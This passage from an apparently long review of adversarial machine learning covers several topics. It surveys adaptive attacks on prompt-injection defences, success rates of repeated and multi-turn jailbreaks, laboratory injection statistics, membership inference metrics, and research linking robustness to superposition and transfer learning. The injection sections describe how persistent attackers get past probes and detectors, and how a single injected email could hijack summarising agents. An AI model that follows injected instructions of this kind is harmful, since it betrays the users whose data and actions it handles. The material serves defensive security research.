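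Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 defences against these attacks. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had generally tested with fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose attack programs with small budgets. Nasr and colleagues achieved success rates above 90% against most of the defences. Two defences that rely on careful wording of the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a fixed list but more than 95% of those from an attacker who adapted.

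Results for MELON, a defence that runs the model twice and compares its actions, give a rough measure of how much inside knowledge helped attackers. Attackers who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and those who knew exactly how it worked succeeded 95% of the time. Secrecy therefore helped the defence a little, but attackers succeeded mostly through effort and feedback.

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selection of scenarios, their automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. With images, by contrast, simple programs find adversarial examples far better than people do. No automated attack on language models is yet as dependable as PGD is on images, so a defence that withstands the automated attacks may still fail against a patient person.

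The 12 defences faced different tests, so they cannot be ranked by their percentages. The attackers also had a lot of computing power and sometimes had information an outsider would not, such as a detector's confidence that an input was an attack. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having, because they stop some unsophisticated attacks.

### Specifying the attacker

A robustness test needs a limit on how much the input may change, while a security test needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Athalye and colleagues write that an attacker might know the network's architecture, its weights, the training algorithm, the training data and any randomness it uses. If the weights are secret, the threat model must also specify whether the attacker can send queries and whether the replies include scores or only labels. An attacker with full access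 to the network is called white-box, and one who can only send queries is called black-box. For other people to test a claim of accuracy under attack, it must state both the limit on changes and the attacker's access, as in "90% accurate when no number in the image changes by more than 0.031 and the attacker has full access".

Testers usually assume a well-informed attacker. This follows a nineteenth-century principle of cryptography, that a system should be safe even if the enemy knows its design. Designs leak, and an owner may not find out when they do. Athalye and colleagues would assume the attacker knows at least the architecture and training algorithm and can send queries, but they accept that the weights can stay secret.

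The attacker also acts after the defender and looks for a way around each new defence, whereas the snow in ImageNet-C stays the same when a classifier gets better at recognising objects in it. If developers repair a defence after a test, the old result no longer applies and somebody has to attack the repaired version.

Attackers need only one method that works, so a single success refutes a claim of security, while failed attacks leave it unproven.

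### Repeated attempts and their cost

Robust accuracy counts each image once, but real attackers can try again. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. A defence that stops 99% of attempts will probably fail against someone who makes a hundred. One of the classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues tested used so much randomness that it misread the same unaltered digit 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could keep resubmitting that digit, with an even chance of an error within about 7 to 14 tries.

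The 63% figure holds only if every target is equally vulnerable. If the attack always succeeds on one task in a hundred and never on the other 99, the average success rate is still 1%, but a hundred attempts at each task break only 1% of them. For an attacker who learns nothing between attempts, a 1% average is compatible with any figure from 1% to 63% after a hundred tries, so testers have to measure how the success rate changes with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports these rates for a model from Anthropic. Strong injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. For equally vulnerable tasks, the formula gives 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred, which suggests that some of the tasks were much harder to attack than others.

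An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts. In a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by the firm Promptfoo, the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attack could continue over several turns of conversation, according to the technology news site VentureBeat.

Attempts also cost money and time, and they risk discovery. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure gets the attacker caught and blocked with probability $q$, the chance of ever succeeding is

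$$\frac{p}{p+q-pq}.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.1$, that is about 9%. Without the risk of being blocked, the same attacker would eventually succeed. Monitoring can therefore make a system much more secure without changing the model or its robustness score.

The computing effort an attack takes matters differently in tests of robustness and tests of security. Athalye and colleagues argue that if an attack takes one second on one classifier and ten seconds on another, the second is no more robust. It is hardly more secure either, because ten seconds would not deter an attacker. Effort protects a system only when it is large compared with what the attacker stands to gain. Good cryptography meets that standard because breaking it would take more computing power than anyone has. As Nasr and colleagues point out, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary processors does not.

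### Injection rates from the laboratories

AI companies now publish how often prompt-injection attacks succeed against their own models. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September. The security firm Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. It later built a stronger attacker by training it for longer on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. Probes are safeguards that check incoming material for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

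| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

The measured attack success rate for Opus 5 rose from under 3% to over 90% between the two tests, although the model had not changed. Opus 5 also looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but less safe against the stronger one. The probes cut the rate for Opus 5 by four fifths, to 18.21%, but the attacker still got through at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. That 18.21% would matter more to someone who can catch and block a persistent attacker than to someone who has to prevent every breach.

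Much of the figure for Fable 5.1 comes from a different model, the older Claude Opus 4.8, which answers any request that a classifier flags as possibly about hacking. The stronger attacker succeeded only on requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and never on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those 2,826 may have been easier to resist, because the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking. Still, a safeguard against misuse sent requests to a model that was easier to hijack, and a test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed this.

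Anthropic calls the stronger attacker a useful but highly permissive stress test. It had practised on the same 40 scenarios, while real attackers usually don't know the details of the system and are easier to catch when they make repeated attempts. The same document reports a much better result on a benchmark of 1,804 injections from public competitions. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen, compared with 9.2% after fifteen for the best model from another company. But people had written those injections to beat other models, so the result shows that Fable 5.1 resists known attacks well, as the developers of the failed defences had also shown for those defences.

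OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the common robustness tests, so it trained another model to attack those models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in outside content. Indirect attacks therefore succeeded nearly 300 times as often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap for an earlier model. The indirect figure matters more for an agent that regularly reads email or web pages.

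The 97.13% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's percentages. VentureBeat found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta publish different kinds of documents and rely on different tests. Unless the attacker, the number of attempts and the safeguards are the same, a lower rate may only mean that the test was easier.

### Four kinds of attack

Prompt injection is only one of the things an owner has to worry about. In its report *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST (2025) provides a standard vocabulary for attacks. For systems that make predictions, such as a skin-lesion classifier, it has three categories:

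- Evasion attacks alter an input so that a finished model gets it wrong. Adversarial examples belong here.
- Poisoning attacks interfere with training, for example by planting bad examples in the data.
- Privacy attacks extract information about the training data or the model. They include membership inference and model inversion, which reconstructs what the training data looked like.

For generative systems, which produce text or images, NIST adds misuse, in which someone gets the system to help with a purpose its owner prohibits. According to an OECD summary, the report also sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge, capabilities and target property, which may be availability (whether the system works at all), integrity (whether its outputs are right) or privacy.

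Robust accuracy covers part of the first category. A classifier could resist every small alteration to its inputs and still have learned from poisoned data, or reveal which patients' records it was trained on.

### Membership inference and misleading averages

An average success rate can hide how much a membership inference attack reveals about individuals. Suppose a model was trained on a clinic's patient records, and an attack is tested on 10,000 records from the training data (members) and 10,000 others (non-members). The attack identifies 10 of the members with certainty and guesses at random on the other 19,990 records. It is right about $10 + 9{,}995 = 10{,}005$ times out of 20,000, or 50.025%, compared with 50% for pure guessing. A second attack could reach the same accuracy by being right 50.025% of the time on every record, without being certain about any of them. Only the first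 attack lets the attacker identify ten particular people as patients at the clinic with certainty.

The usual measure separates them. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argues for fixing the false-positive rate (the share of non-members that the attack flags by mistake) at a level such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members that it flags) there. Guessing gives equal rates. The attack that is certain about ten people does much better when the limit is strict:

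| False-positive rate | True-positive rate | Compared with guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.05% | About the same |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | Twice as high |
| 0.001% | 0.101% | About 100 times as high |

An attacker also needs a low false-positive rate. Suppose an attacker checks 100,000 people, 100 of whom are patients in a clinic's training data. With a false-positive rate of 3%, the attack wrongly flags about 3,000 people, so even if it finds all 100 patients, only about one in 31 flagged people is a patient. With a false-positive rate of 0.001%, it wrongly flags about one person, so even if it finds just 10 patients, about 10 of the 11 people it flags are patients.

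Earlier studies often reported results equivalent to false-positive rates between 3% and 40%. The stricter measure can also show that an attack is less dangerous than it seemed. One well-known method, which judges each record by the model's loss on it, found no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is worse than guessing. *LeakBoost* (2026) still gives the AUROC, which averages over all false-positive rates, but only for comparison with older studies.

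However, very low false-alarm rates take a lot of data to measure. At a rate of 0.001%, a tester expects one false alarm in 100,000 non-members, and few hospitals have that many spare records.

### Is robustness the right goal?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that work on adversarial examples has little to do with security. The usual test allows only small changes to an image that somebody else has chosen, and few real attackers face that restriction. A vandal who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and a spammer can rewrite the whole message. An attacker who can submit any image can look for one that the classifier already gets wrong, so lowering the ordinary error rate may improve security more than making the classifier resistant to small changes.

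Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) add an economic argument in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. Robust models are expensive and usually less accurate. Many organisations are unlikely to be attacked, or could deal with an attack more cheaply through a measure outside the model. For instance, an insurer worried about clinics that doctor their photographs of moles could audit the clinics with unusually many malignant results. Raff and colleagues accept that some systems need robust models.

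Evidence from real attacks gives this view some support. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector based on machine learning. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as cropping or blurring a company's logo.

But criminals use simple tricks when those work, and a defence that blocks them gives criminals a reason to try harder. They may not need gradients to succeed, since participants in the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran needed only persistence and ordinary language. A successful attack on software is also easy to repeat. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes, which could hijack every vulnerable agent that summarises it. Cross cites EchoLeak, a real flaw that could have let an injection take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without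 the user doing anything.

These arguments are compatible if the worst-case test sets realistic limits on the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues object to one rule about what attackers may do, and a tester can replace it with a realistic one and then search for the worst attack it allows. Raff and colleagues advise looking for protection outside the model, but that protection needs the same kind of test. Anthropic's browser agent, for example, uses probes on what the model reads and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 10 of 110 scenarios without these safeguards and in none with both switched on. However, the attacks had been developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to the new safeguards.

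## Robustness and interpretability: adversarial training and overlapping features

Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on images altered slightly in the ways that most increase its loss, also seems to make the classifier easier to understand. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared maps of the loss gradient, which show how strongly each pixel affects the loss. The maps of ordinary networks looked like noise. Those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people notice, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping.

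They also altered images far beyond the limit used in training. The altered images that fooled an ordinary network looked like noisy versions of the originals, while those that fooled a robust network often looked like objects from the wrong category. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found a similar difference inside the networks. They could approximately rebuild an image from a robust network's internal activations and see directly what the network's features responded to.

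Tsipras and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads to clearer gradient maps because it makes a network insensitive to tiny pixel changes, which people also ignore. The network then has to rely on things that people also see. They called their experiments "only exploratory", and their evidence consisted of pictures, which can mislead. Adebayo and colleagues showed that even an edge detector can produce convincing "explanations". But plain gradients passed their test, which replaces a network's weights with random ones, and the same method produced both the noisy maps and the clear ones, so the difference must come from the networks.

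### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that ordinary networks rely on real patterns that people can't see. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two categories, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

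$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0.$$

It is robust if it remains useful after the worst alteration $\delta$ within the attacker's limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\big] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second. In the artificial task that Tsipras and colleagues used to argue that robustness can reduce accuracy, only the strong clue is robust. Its average agreement with the label is $0.95-0.05$, or 0.90, and the attacker's shift lowers it only to 0.84. The same shift changes each weak clue's average agreement from 0.03 to −0.03. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will use both kinds of clue.

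To find out whether photographs contain non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that appear to have the wrong labels. For example, they slightly altered a picture of a dog until an ordinary classifier classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on only these altered images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

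| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a version of ImageNet with a few broad categories |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random category | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a category set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because its labels followed a fixed rule. If the rule labelled every dog a "cat", a network that learned from the visible dog would call real dogs cats. The new network could do well on real photographs only by learning from the alterations, so these must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats. When the categories were random, the alterations might also have added faint traces of visible cat features, but a follow-up by Gabriel Goh found that such traces account for only a small amount of accuracy.

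Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations in an adversarially trained network. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on these new images did well on both unaltered and attacked photographs. When they made the images with an ordinary network instead, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness.

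On this account, if a network recognises cats partly by a pattern that looks like noise, a faithful explanation has to include that pattern. The gradient maps of ordinary networks may therefore look noisy because they are faithful. An explanation that shows only ears and whiskers is more plausible but leaves out part of what the network used. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that developers have to change how they train the network, because a better explanation method can't solve this problem.

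The account does not cover every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that leave a new network trained on them with nothing useful about real images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes exist. They argue only that useful non-robust features are enough to keep networks vulnerable unless training discourages their use.

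### How overlap helps an attacker

Non-robust features are properties of the data. A newer account looks at how the network stores its features. In superposition, the features outnumber the dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, add the condition that the network can still approximately recover each feature. If $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction, with length 1, then reading off feature $j$ gives

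$$a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

Interference is the sum of what other features contribute to a reading. It is usually small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate features in combinations that never occur naturally.

Suppose a network stores 100 features in 20 dimensions. Even in the best arrangement, the typical overlap $v_i\cdot v_j$ has a size of about 0.2, and for simplicity we can give every pair exactly that size. The attacker wants a feature that is absent to look present, but doesn't touch it. They raise each of the other 99 features by 0.05 if its overlap with the target is positive, and lower it by 0.05 if the overlap is negative. The whole alteration has a length of $0.05\sqrt{99}$, or 0.50, and it moves the reading of the target by

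$$99 \times 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.99.$$

If features range from 0 to 1, the absent feature now looks fully present. Increases and decreases chosen at random would typically move its reading by only 0.10. A change of the same length applied to that feature alone would move the reading by 0.50, so the indirect route is about twice as effective. That route would have no effect if the features did not overlap. Real networks can suppress some interference by ignoring weak readings, but this works best when the interference is small.

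*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that vulnerability to adversarial attack more than tripled in very small networks as superposition formed. The authors hesitated to say how much this explained adversarial examples in practice.

### Changing one and measuring the other

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, went further and tested whether each property affects the other. Their toy network squeezes 100 input features into 20 dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them:

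$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b),$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Because the researchers choose the features, they can measure superposition exactly, as the number of features stored per dimension. They control it through sparsity, the share of the time that a feature is zero. When features are rarely active together, interference seldom does damage, so the network packs more of them in.

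Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks at different levels of sparsity and attacked each with alterations a tenth as long as the average input. Networks with more features per dimension were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. To test the reverse effect, they trained networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks at the same sparsity.

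In these toy networks, superposition and robustness seem to influence each other. The effect of superposition on robustness is slightly less certain, because changing the sparsity also changes the data being attacked. Gorton and Lewis think this would hide the effect rather than create it, since fewer active features should make a network harder to attack. The arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as the amount of superposition, because robust networks often withstood attacks better than their number of features per dimension predicted.

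### Attacks that follow the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues asked whether the overlaps predict which alterations an attacker will find. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one category, and the correct answer is the category with the most evidence in total. They can therefore work out the correct answer even after an attack. A small linear network squeezes the evidence through a bottleneck, a layer with fewer dimensions than there are categories. If $W_e$ is the matrix that does the squeezing and $w_c$ is the direction for category $c$, the most efficient way to push an input from category $j$ towards category $k$ is

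$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

The attacker should change each piece of evidence according to how closely its direction matches the difference between the two categories, even if it is evidence for a third category. PGD, the standard attack, made almost exactly these changes. The cosine similarity (1 for a perfect match, 0 for unrelated directions) between PGD's changes and the expected ones was 0.97 with six categories in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 categories in 30 dimensions.

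The overlaps also predicted whether an attack on one network would work on another. When the input features were independent, each network arranged them differently and only 5% of attacks transferred, compared with 98% when correlations in the data forced every network into nearly the same arrangement. Ilyas and colleagues propose that attacks transfer because networks learn the same non-robust features. The two explanations are compatible, since networks that learn from the same data may share both the features and their arrangement.

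When the network had as many dimensions as categories, Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attacks in 1,000 attempts. This is not very surprising, because the task has a simple exact rule that an uncompressed network can learn and its data contain no misleading patterns, so compression was the only likely source of errors. The experiment shows that superposition is sufficient to create adversarial examples but, as Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge, not that it is necessary.

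They then inserted bottlenecks into image classifiers. When a bottleneck squeezed CIFAR-10's ten categories into two dimensions, the overlaps between categories predicted how an attack would affect the scores of categories other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. An attack that made a truck look like a car, for example, also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Yet ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, which have plenty of room for ten categories, also misclassify almost every image under attack, so overlap between the categories in the last layer can't be the main cause of their vulnerability. Features in earlier layers may overlap more, but nobody has a complete list of them.

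Even without an inserted bottleneck, a network may use only a few of its dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, until most of the variation in a 384-dimensional layer fitted into 6 dimensions instead of 29. The correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79, so a routine training setting can make this kind of attack more important.

### Seventy features that disappeared

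In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition because it makes a network drop its non-robust features, and the remaining features need less room.

Elimadi used the same toy network as Gorton and Lewis but built two kinds of feature into the data. He multiplied 30 features by 6.0 and called them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. At all four levels of sparsity, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. An ordinary network kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

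The match is perfect, but the data made a perfect match very likely. The attack is a tenth as long as the average input, and the 30 large features account for nearly all of that length. Elimadi's published code implies an average length of about 9 to 14, depending on the sparsity, so the attack has a length of about 0.9 to 1.4. The 70 small features never exceed 0.2, so the attacker can change any one of them by more than four times its entire range, or change all of them at once by more than half their range. A large feature is at least 4.7 when active, so the same attack can't hide it.

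A network also loses little by ignoring the small features, because together they make up only about 0.3% of the squared size of the inputs. Ignoring them removes 70 easy targets. Small size alone did not make the ordinary network drop these features, so adversarial training caused the loss. But Elimadi's choice of 6.0 and 0.2 practically settled which features would be lost. A more informative experiment would use an attack smaller than the range of the weak features, or reduce the difference between the two kinds of feature step by step.

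Elimadi also uses "non-robust" differently from Ilyas and colleagues, who use it for a pattern that helps to predict a label until an attacker reverses it. His network reconstructs its input rather than predicting labels, and he calls his version an approximation. His other experiment, in which all 100 features had the same range, is better evidence for the general idea. Adversarial training again made the network drop more features than ordinary training did, but the data had no robust and non-robust groups, so the experiment can't show that the lost features were non-robust.

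### Real networks

Gorton and Lewis also studied versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, trained to resist attacks of different sizes. Nobody can yet directly adjust superposition in such a network, so they could test only whether robustness affects superposition. They also couldn't measure superposition directly, so as a proxy they used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite activations as a few active features. With the number of active features held fixed, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately.

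Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail, so its activations may vary in simpler ways and be easier to reconstruct however much the features overlap. Reconstruction is also a poor guide to how many features exist, as Korznikov and colleagues showed with artificial data. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the toy and ResNet18 experiments use different proxies, so the second does not simply confirm the first. Gorton and Lewis also describe layers with 256 to 2,048 dimensions. Those are the widths of the larger ResNet-50, so their paper has either the network or the widths wrong.

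Other evidence goes against a simple link. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used autoencoders but measured how evenly the activity was spread over the features. If feature $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of all activity, the effective number of features is

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}.$$

Four equally active features give $F=4$. If one of the four accounts for 97% of the activity and the others for 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition.

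Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can increase superposition as well as reduce it. If superposition causes vulnerability, the training should reduce it everywhere. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the effective number of features fell by up to half in the early layers but grew up to fourfold in the deep ones. In smaller networks, it tended to rise when the task was easy and the network had spare capacity, and to fall when the task was hard or the network was small. The researchers suggest that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding defensive features, while one without it has to give up some features.

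This does not flatly contradict Gorton and Lewis, whose networks had to learn the harder ImageNet task. The new measure is also a proxy that depends on the quality of the autoencoder and can rise because a network uses its existing features more evenly. But if $F$ measures superposition reasonably well, the result rules out the claim that networks can become robust only by reducing it.

Researchers still need to test whether reducing the overlap between features in a real network makes attacks harder. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) may make this test possible. It reports a way to fine-tune language models so that their features are nearly at right angles, without making the models worse at the task, but leaves the effect on adversarial attacks as an open question.

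### Do people understand robust networks better?

There is good reason to expect less superposition to help interpretability. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods for studying the inside of networks, explains that people are more likely to describe a neuron wrongly or incompletely when it responds to several unrelated things. But neither Elimadi nor Bereska and colleagues tested whether reducing superposition makes a network easier to interpret, and both leave the question open. If robust networks with more effective features are also easier to understand, the reason can't be that they have fewer features to keep apart.

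The evidence that robust networks are easier to understand still comes largely from pictures. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues noted in 2020 that nobody had yet done an in-depth study with human subjects of whether robust networks see as people do. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) measured how closely each network's gradients matched a separate estimate of how an image would have to change to look more natural. The match improved with robustness up to a point and then got worse, so the most robust network doesn't necessarily have the clearest gradients. This comparison was automatic and didn't involve human subjects.

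*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* compared four robust ImageNet classifiers with people. It used 1,008 images, each generated so that two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, for example because one labeled it a lion and the other a race car. Sixty participants chose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with individual participants 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images generated to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority choice of the other participants predicted each individual's choices with at least 85% accuracy.

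The classifiers' scores had to average about 50%, because on every image one of the two classifiers agreed with the participant and the other did not. The experiment shows that none of the four matched people's judgments better than the others did. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, the more robust classifiers did not agree with participants significantly more often.

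The study used unusual images and included no ordinary classifiers, so it doesn't show that adversarial training fails to bring networks closer to people. In an earlier experiment that it cites, which used small, simple images, people tended to agree with the robust classifier when it and an ordinary one disagreed.

People can also agree with a network without understanding it. Someone who assumed that one of the 17 classifiers would give the same answer as they did would have been right about two thirds of the time, compared with half the time by guessing. Researchers could test whether adversarial training improves interpretability by using the prediction task that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. They would show people the gradient maps of a robust and an ordinary classifier and ask them to predict each one's answers, including on images it misclassifies. None of the studies described here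 ran this test.

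## Robustness and flexibility: robust image models on new tasks

Adversarially trained networks seem to rely more on patterns that people can see, and these patterns might also help with new tasks. But adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on the original task, and networks that are more accurate on ImageNet tend to make better starting points for other tasks. Transfer learning experiments can show which effect is stronger, though this depends on how the developer adapts the network.

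### Two measures of transfer

Most of an image classifier's layers turn an image $x$ into a list of features $h(x)$, and the last layer turns the features into a score for each category. To use an ImageNet classifier for a new task, such as naming flowers, a developer replaces the last layer with one that has a score for each kind of flower:

$$s = W\,h(x) + b.$$

In the frozen-feature test, also called linear probing, training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. Each score is a weighted sum of features the network already had, so accuracy on held-out flowers measures how well those features separate the new categories.

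Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so the network can also develop features it lacked. This usually gives higher accuracy but takes more computation. The resulting accuracy measures how good the old weights are as a starting point, and a network with mediocre features can still do well if the new task has enough images to improve them.

### Twelve new tasks

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), Salman, Ilyas and colleagues used both tests on 12 image collections, each with between 2,040 and 75,750 training images. They trained four ResNets of different sizes on ImageNet in the ordinary way, and also adversarially with limits between 0.01 and 5 on the total distance an attack could move an image. Adversarial training with a limit of 3 lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.8% to 62.8%.

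For each new task, they searched for the best network, the best training settings and, for the robust models, the best attack limit. They then ran the best combination ten times with new random seeds and averaged the results.

| New task | Frozen features, robust | Frozen features, ordinary | Full fine-tuning, robust | Full fine-tuning, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 44.24% | 38.52% | 86.26% | 86.19% |
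| Bird species | 50.75% | 48.40% | 76.41% | 75.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.50% | 81.29% | 98.70% | 97.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.16% | 60.08% | 89.22% | 86.20% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 92.54% | 90.01% | 95.67% | 94.85% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 85.16% | 82.87% | 87.92% | 86.54% |
| Car models | 51.35% | 44.54% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| Textures | 70.38% | 70.32% | 77.05% | 76.11% |
| Flowers | 92.05% | 91.83% | 96.94% | 97.13% |
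| Food | 69.32% | 65.73% | 89.10% | 88.61% |
| Pet breeds | 92.08% | 91.92% | 94.36% | 94.43% |
| Scenes | 58.80% | 56.02% | 64.97% | 63.90% |

With frozen features, the robust models did better on every task, by an average of 5.2 percentage points. But the two CIFAR datasets account for more than half of the total gain, and on textures, flowers and pets the difference was less than a quarter of a point. With full fine-tuning, the average gain was 0.8 points. The robust models were significantly better on eight tasks, while the differences for aircraft, cars, flowers and pets could be due to chance.

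The search favoured the robust models because it covered more than one attack limit for them but only one kind of ordinary training. New random seeds guard against a lucky training run, but they don't remove this advantage. It could matter for a gap of 0.2 points but is unlikely to matter much for one of 21 points.

The ordinary models' low scores are a bigger reason to doubt the 21-point gap on CIFAR-100. A year earlier, in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) had found that frozen features from an ordinary ResNet-50 did better on CIFAR-100 than those from a robust one, scoring 72.8% against 68.9%. The ordinary ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues tested reached only 55.6%. Both teams enlarged the small CIFAR images, so some other difference in training or processing must explain the 17-point difference between the two ordinary networks. Salman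 and colleagues' best robust result, 81.2%, is only about eight points above Shafahi and colleagues' ordinary one.

Robust networks were also better starting points for locating objects in photographs and tracing their outlines. In those tests, Salman and colleagues compared the best of several robust networks with a single ordinary one.

### Accuracy and robustness as separate effects

Salman and colleagues propose that accuracy and robustness each improve transfer when the other stays the same. To test the effect of accuracy, they trained six types of network with the same attack limit of 3. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet were also more accurate on CIFAR-10 after full fine-tuning. ImageNet accuracy accounted for 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy among these robust networks, compared with 79% among ordinary networks.

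The effect of robustness is harder to isolate, because making a network robust also makes it less accurate. To find a robust and an ordinary network with about the same ImageNet accuracy, one usually has to compare different types of network, as in this selection from their results for full fine-tuning:

| Network | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Pet breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161, ordinary | 77.37% | 86.53% | 86.22% | 94.55% |
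| DenseNet-161, robust | 66.12% | 88.65% | 84.35% | 91.85% |
| MobileNet-v2, ordinary | 65.26% | 80.02% | 76.51% | 89.78% |

The robust DenseNet and the ordinary MobileNet are about equally accurate on ImageNet, but the DenseNet does better on all three new tasks. That fits the hypothesis, although MobileNet's much smaller size may explain part of the difference.

The two DenseNets differ only in their training. The gain from robustness outweighed the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100, but not on Caltech-256 or pets. The robust DenseNet beat the ordinary one on only two of the seven tasks for which Salman and colleagues give such figures, the two CIFAR collections. A limit of 3 is evidently too high for most tasks, so the robust models' good results across all 12 tasks depend on choosing the limit separately for each.

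Networks can also be trained on images with altered textures so that they rely less on texture. These networks transferred worse than adversarially trained ones on every task in the comparison.

### Why the best attack limit varies

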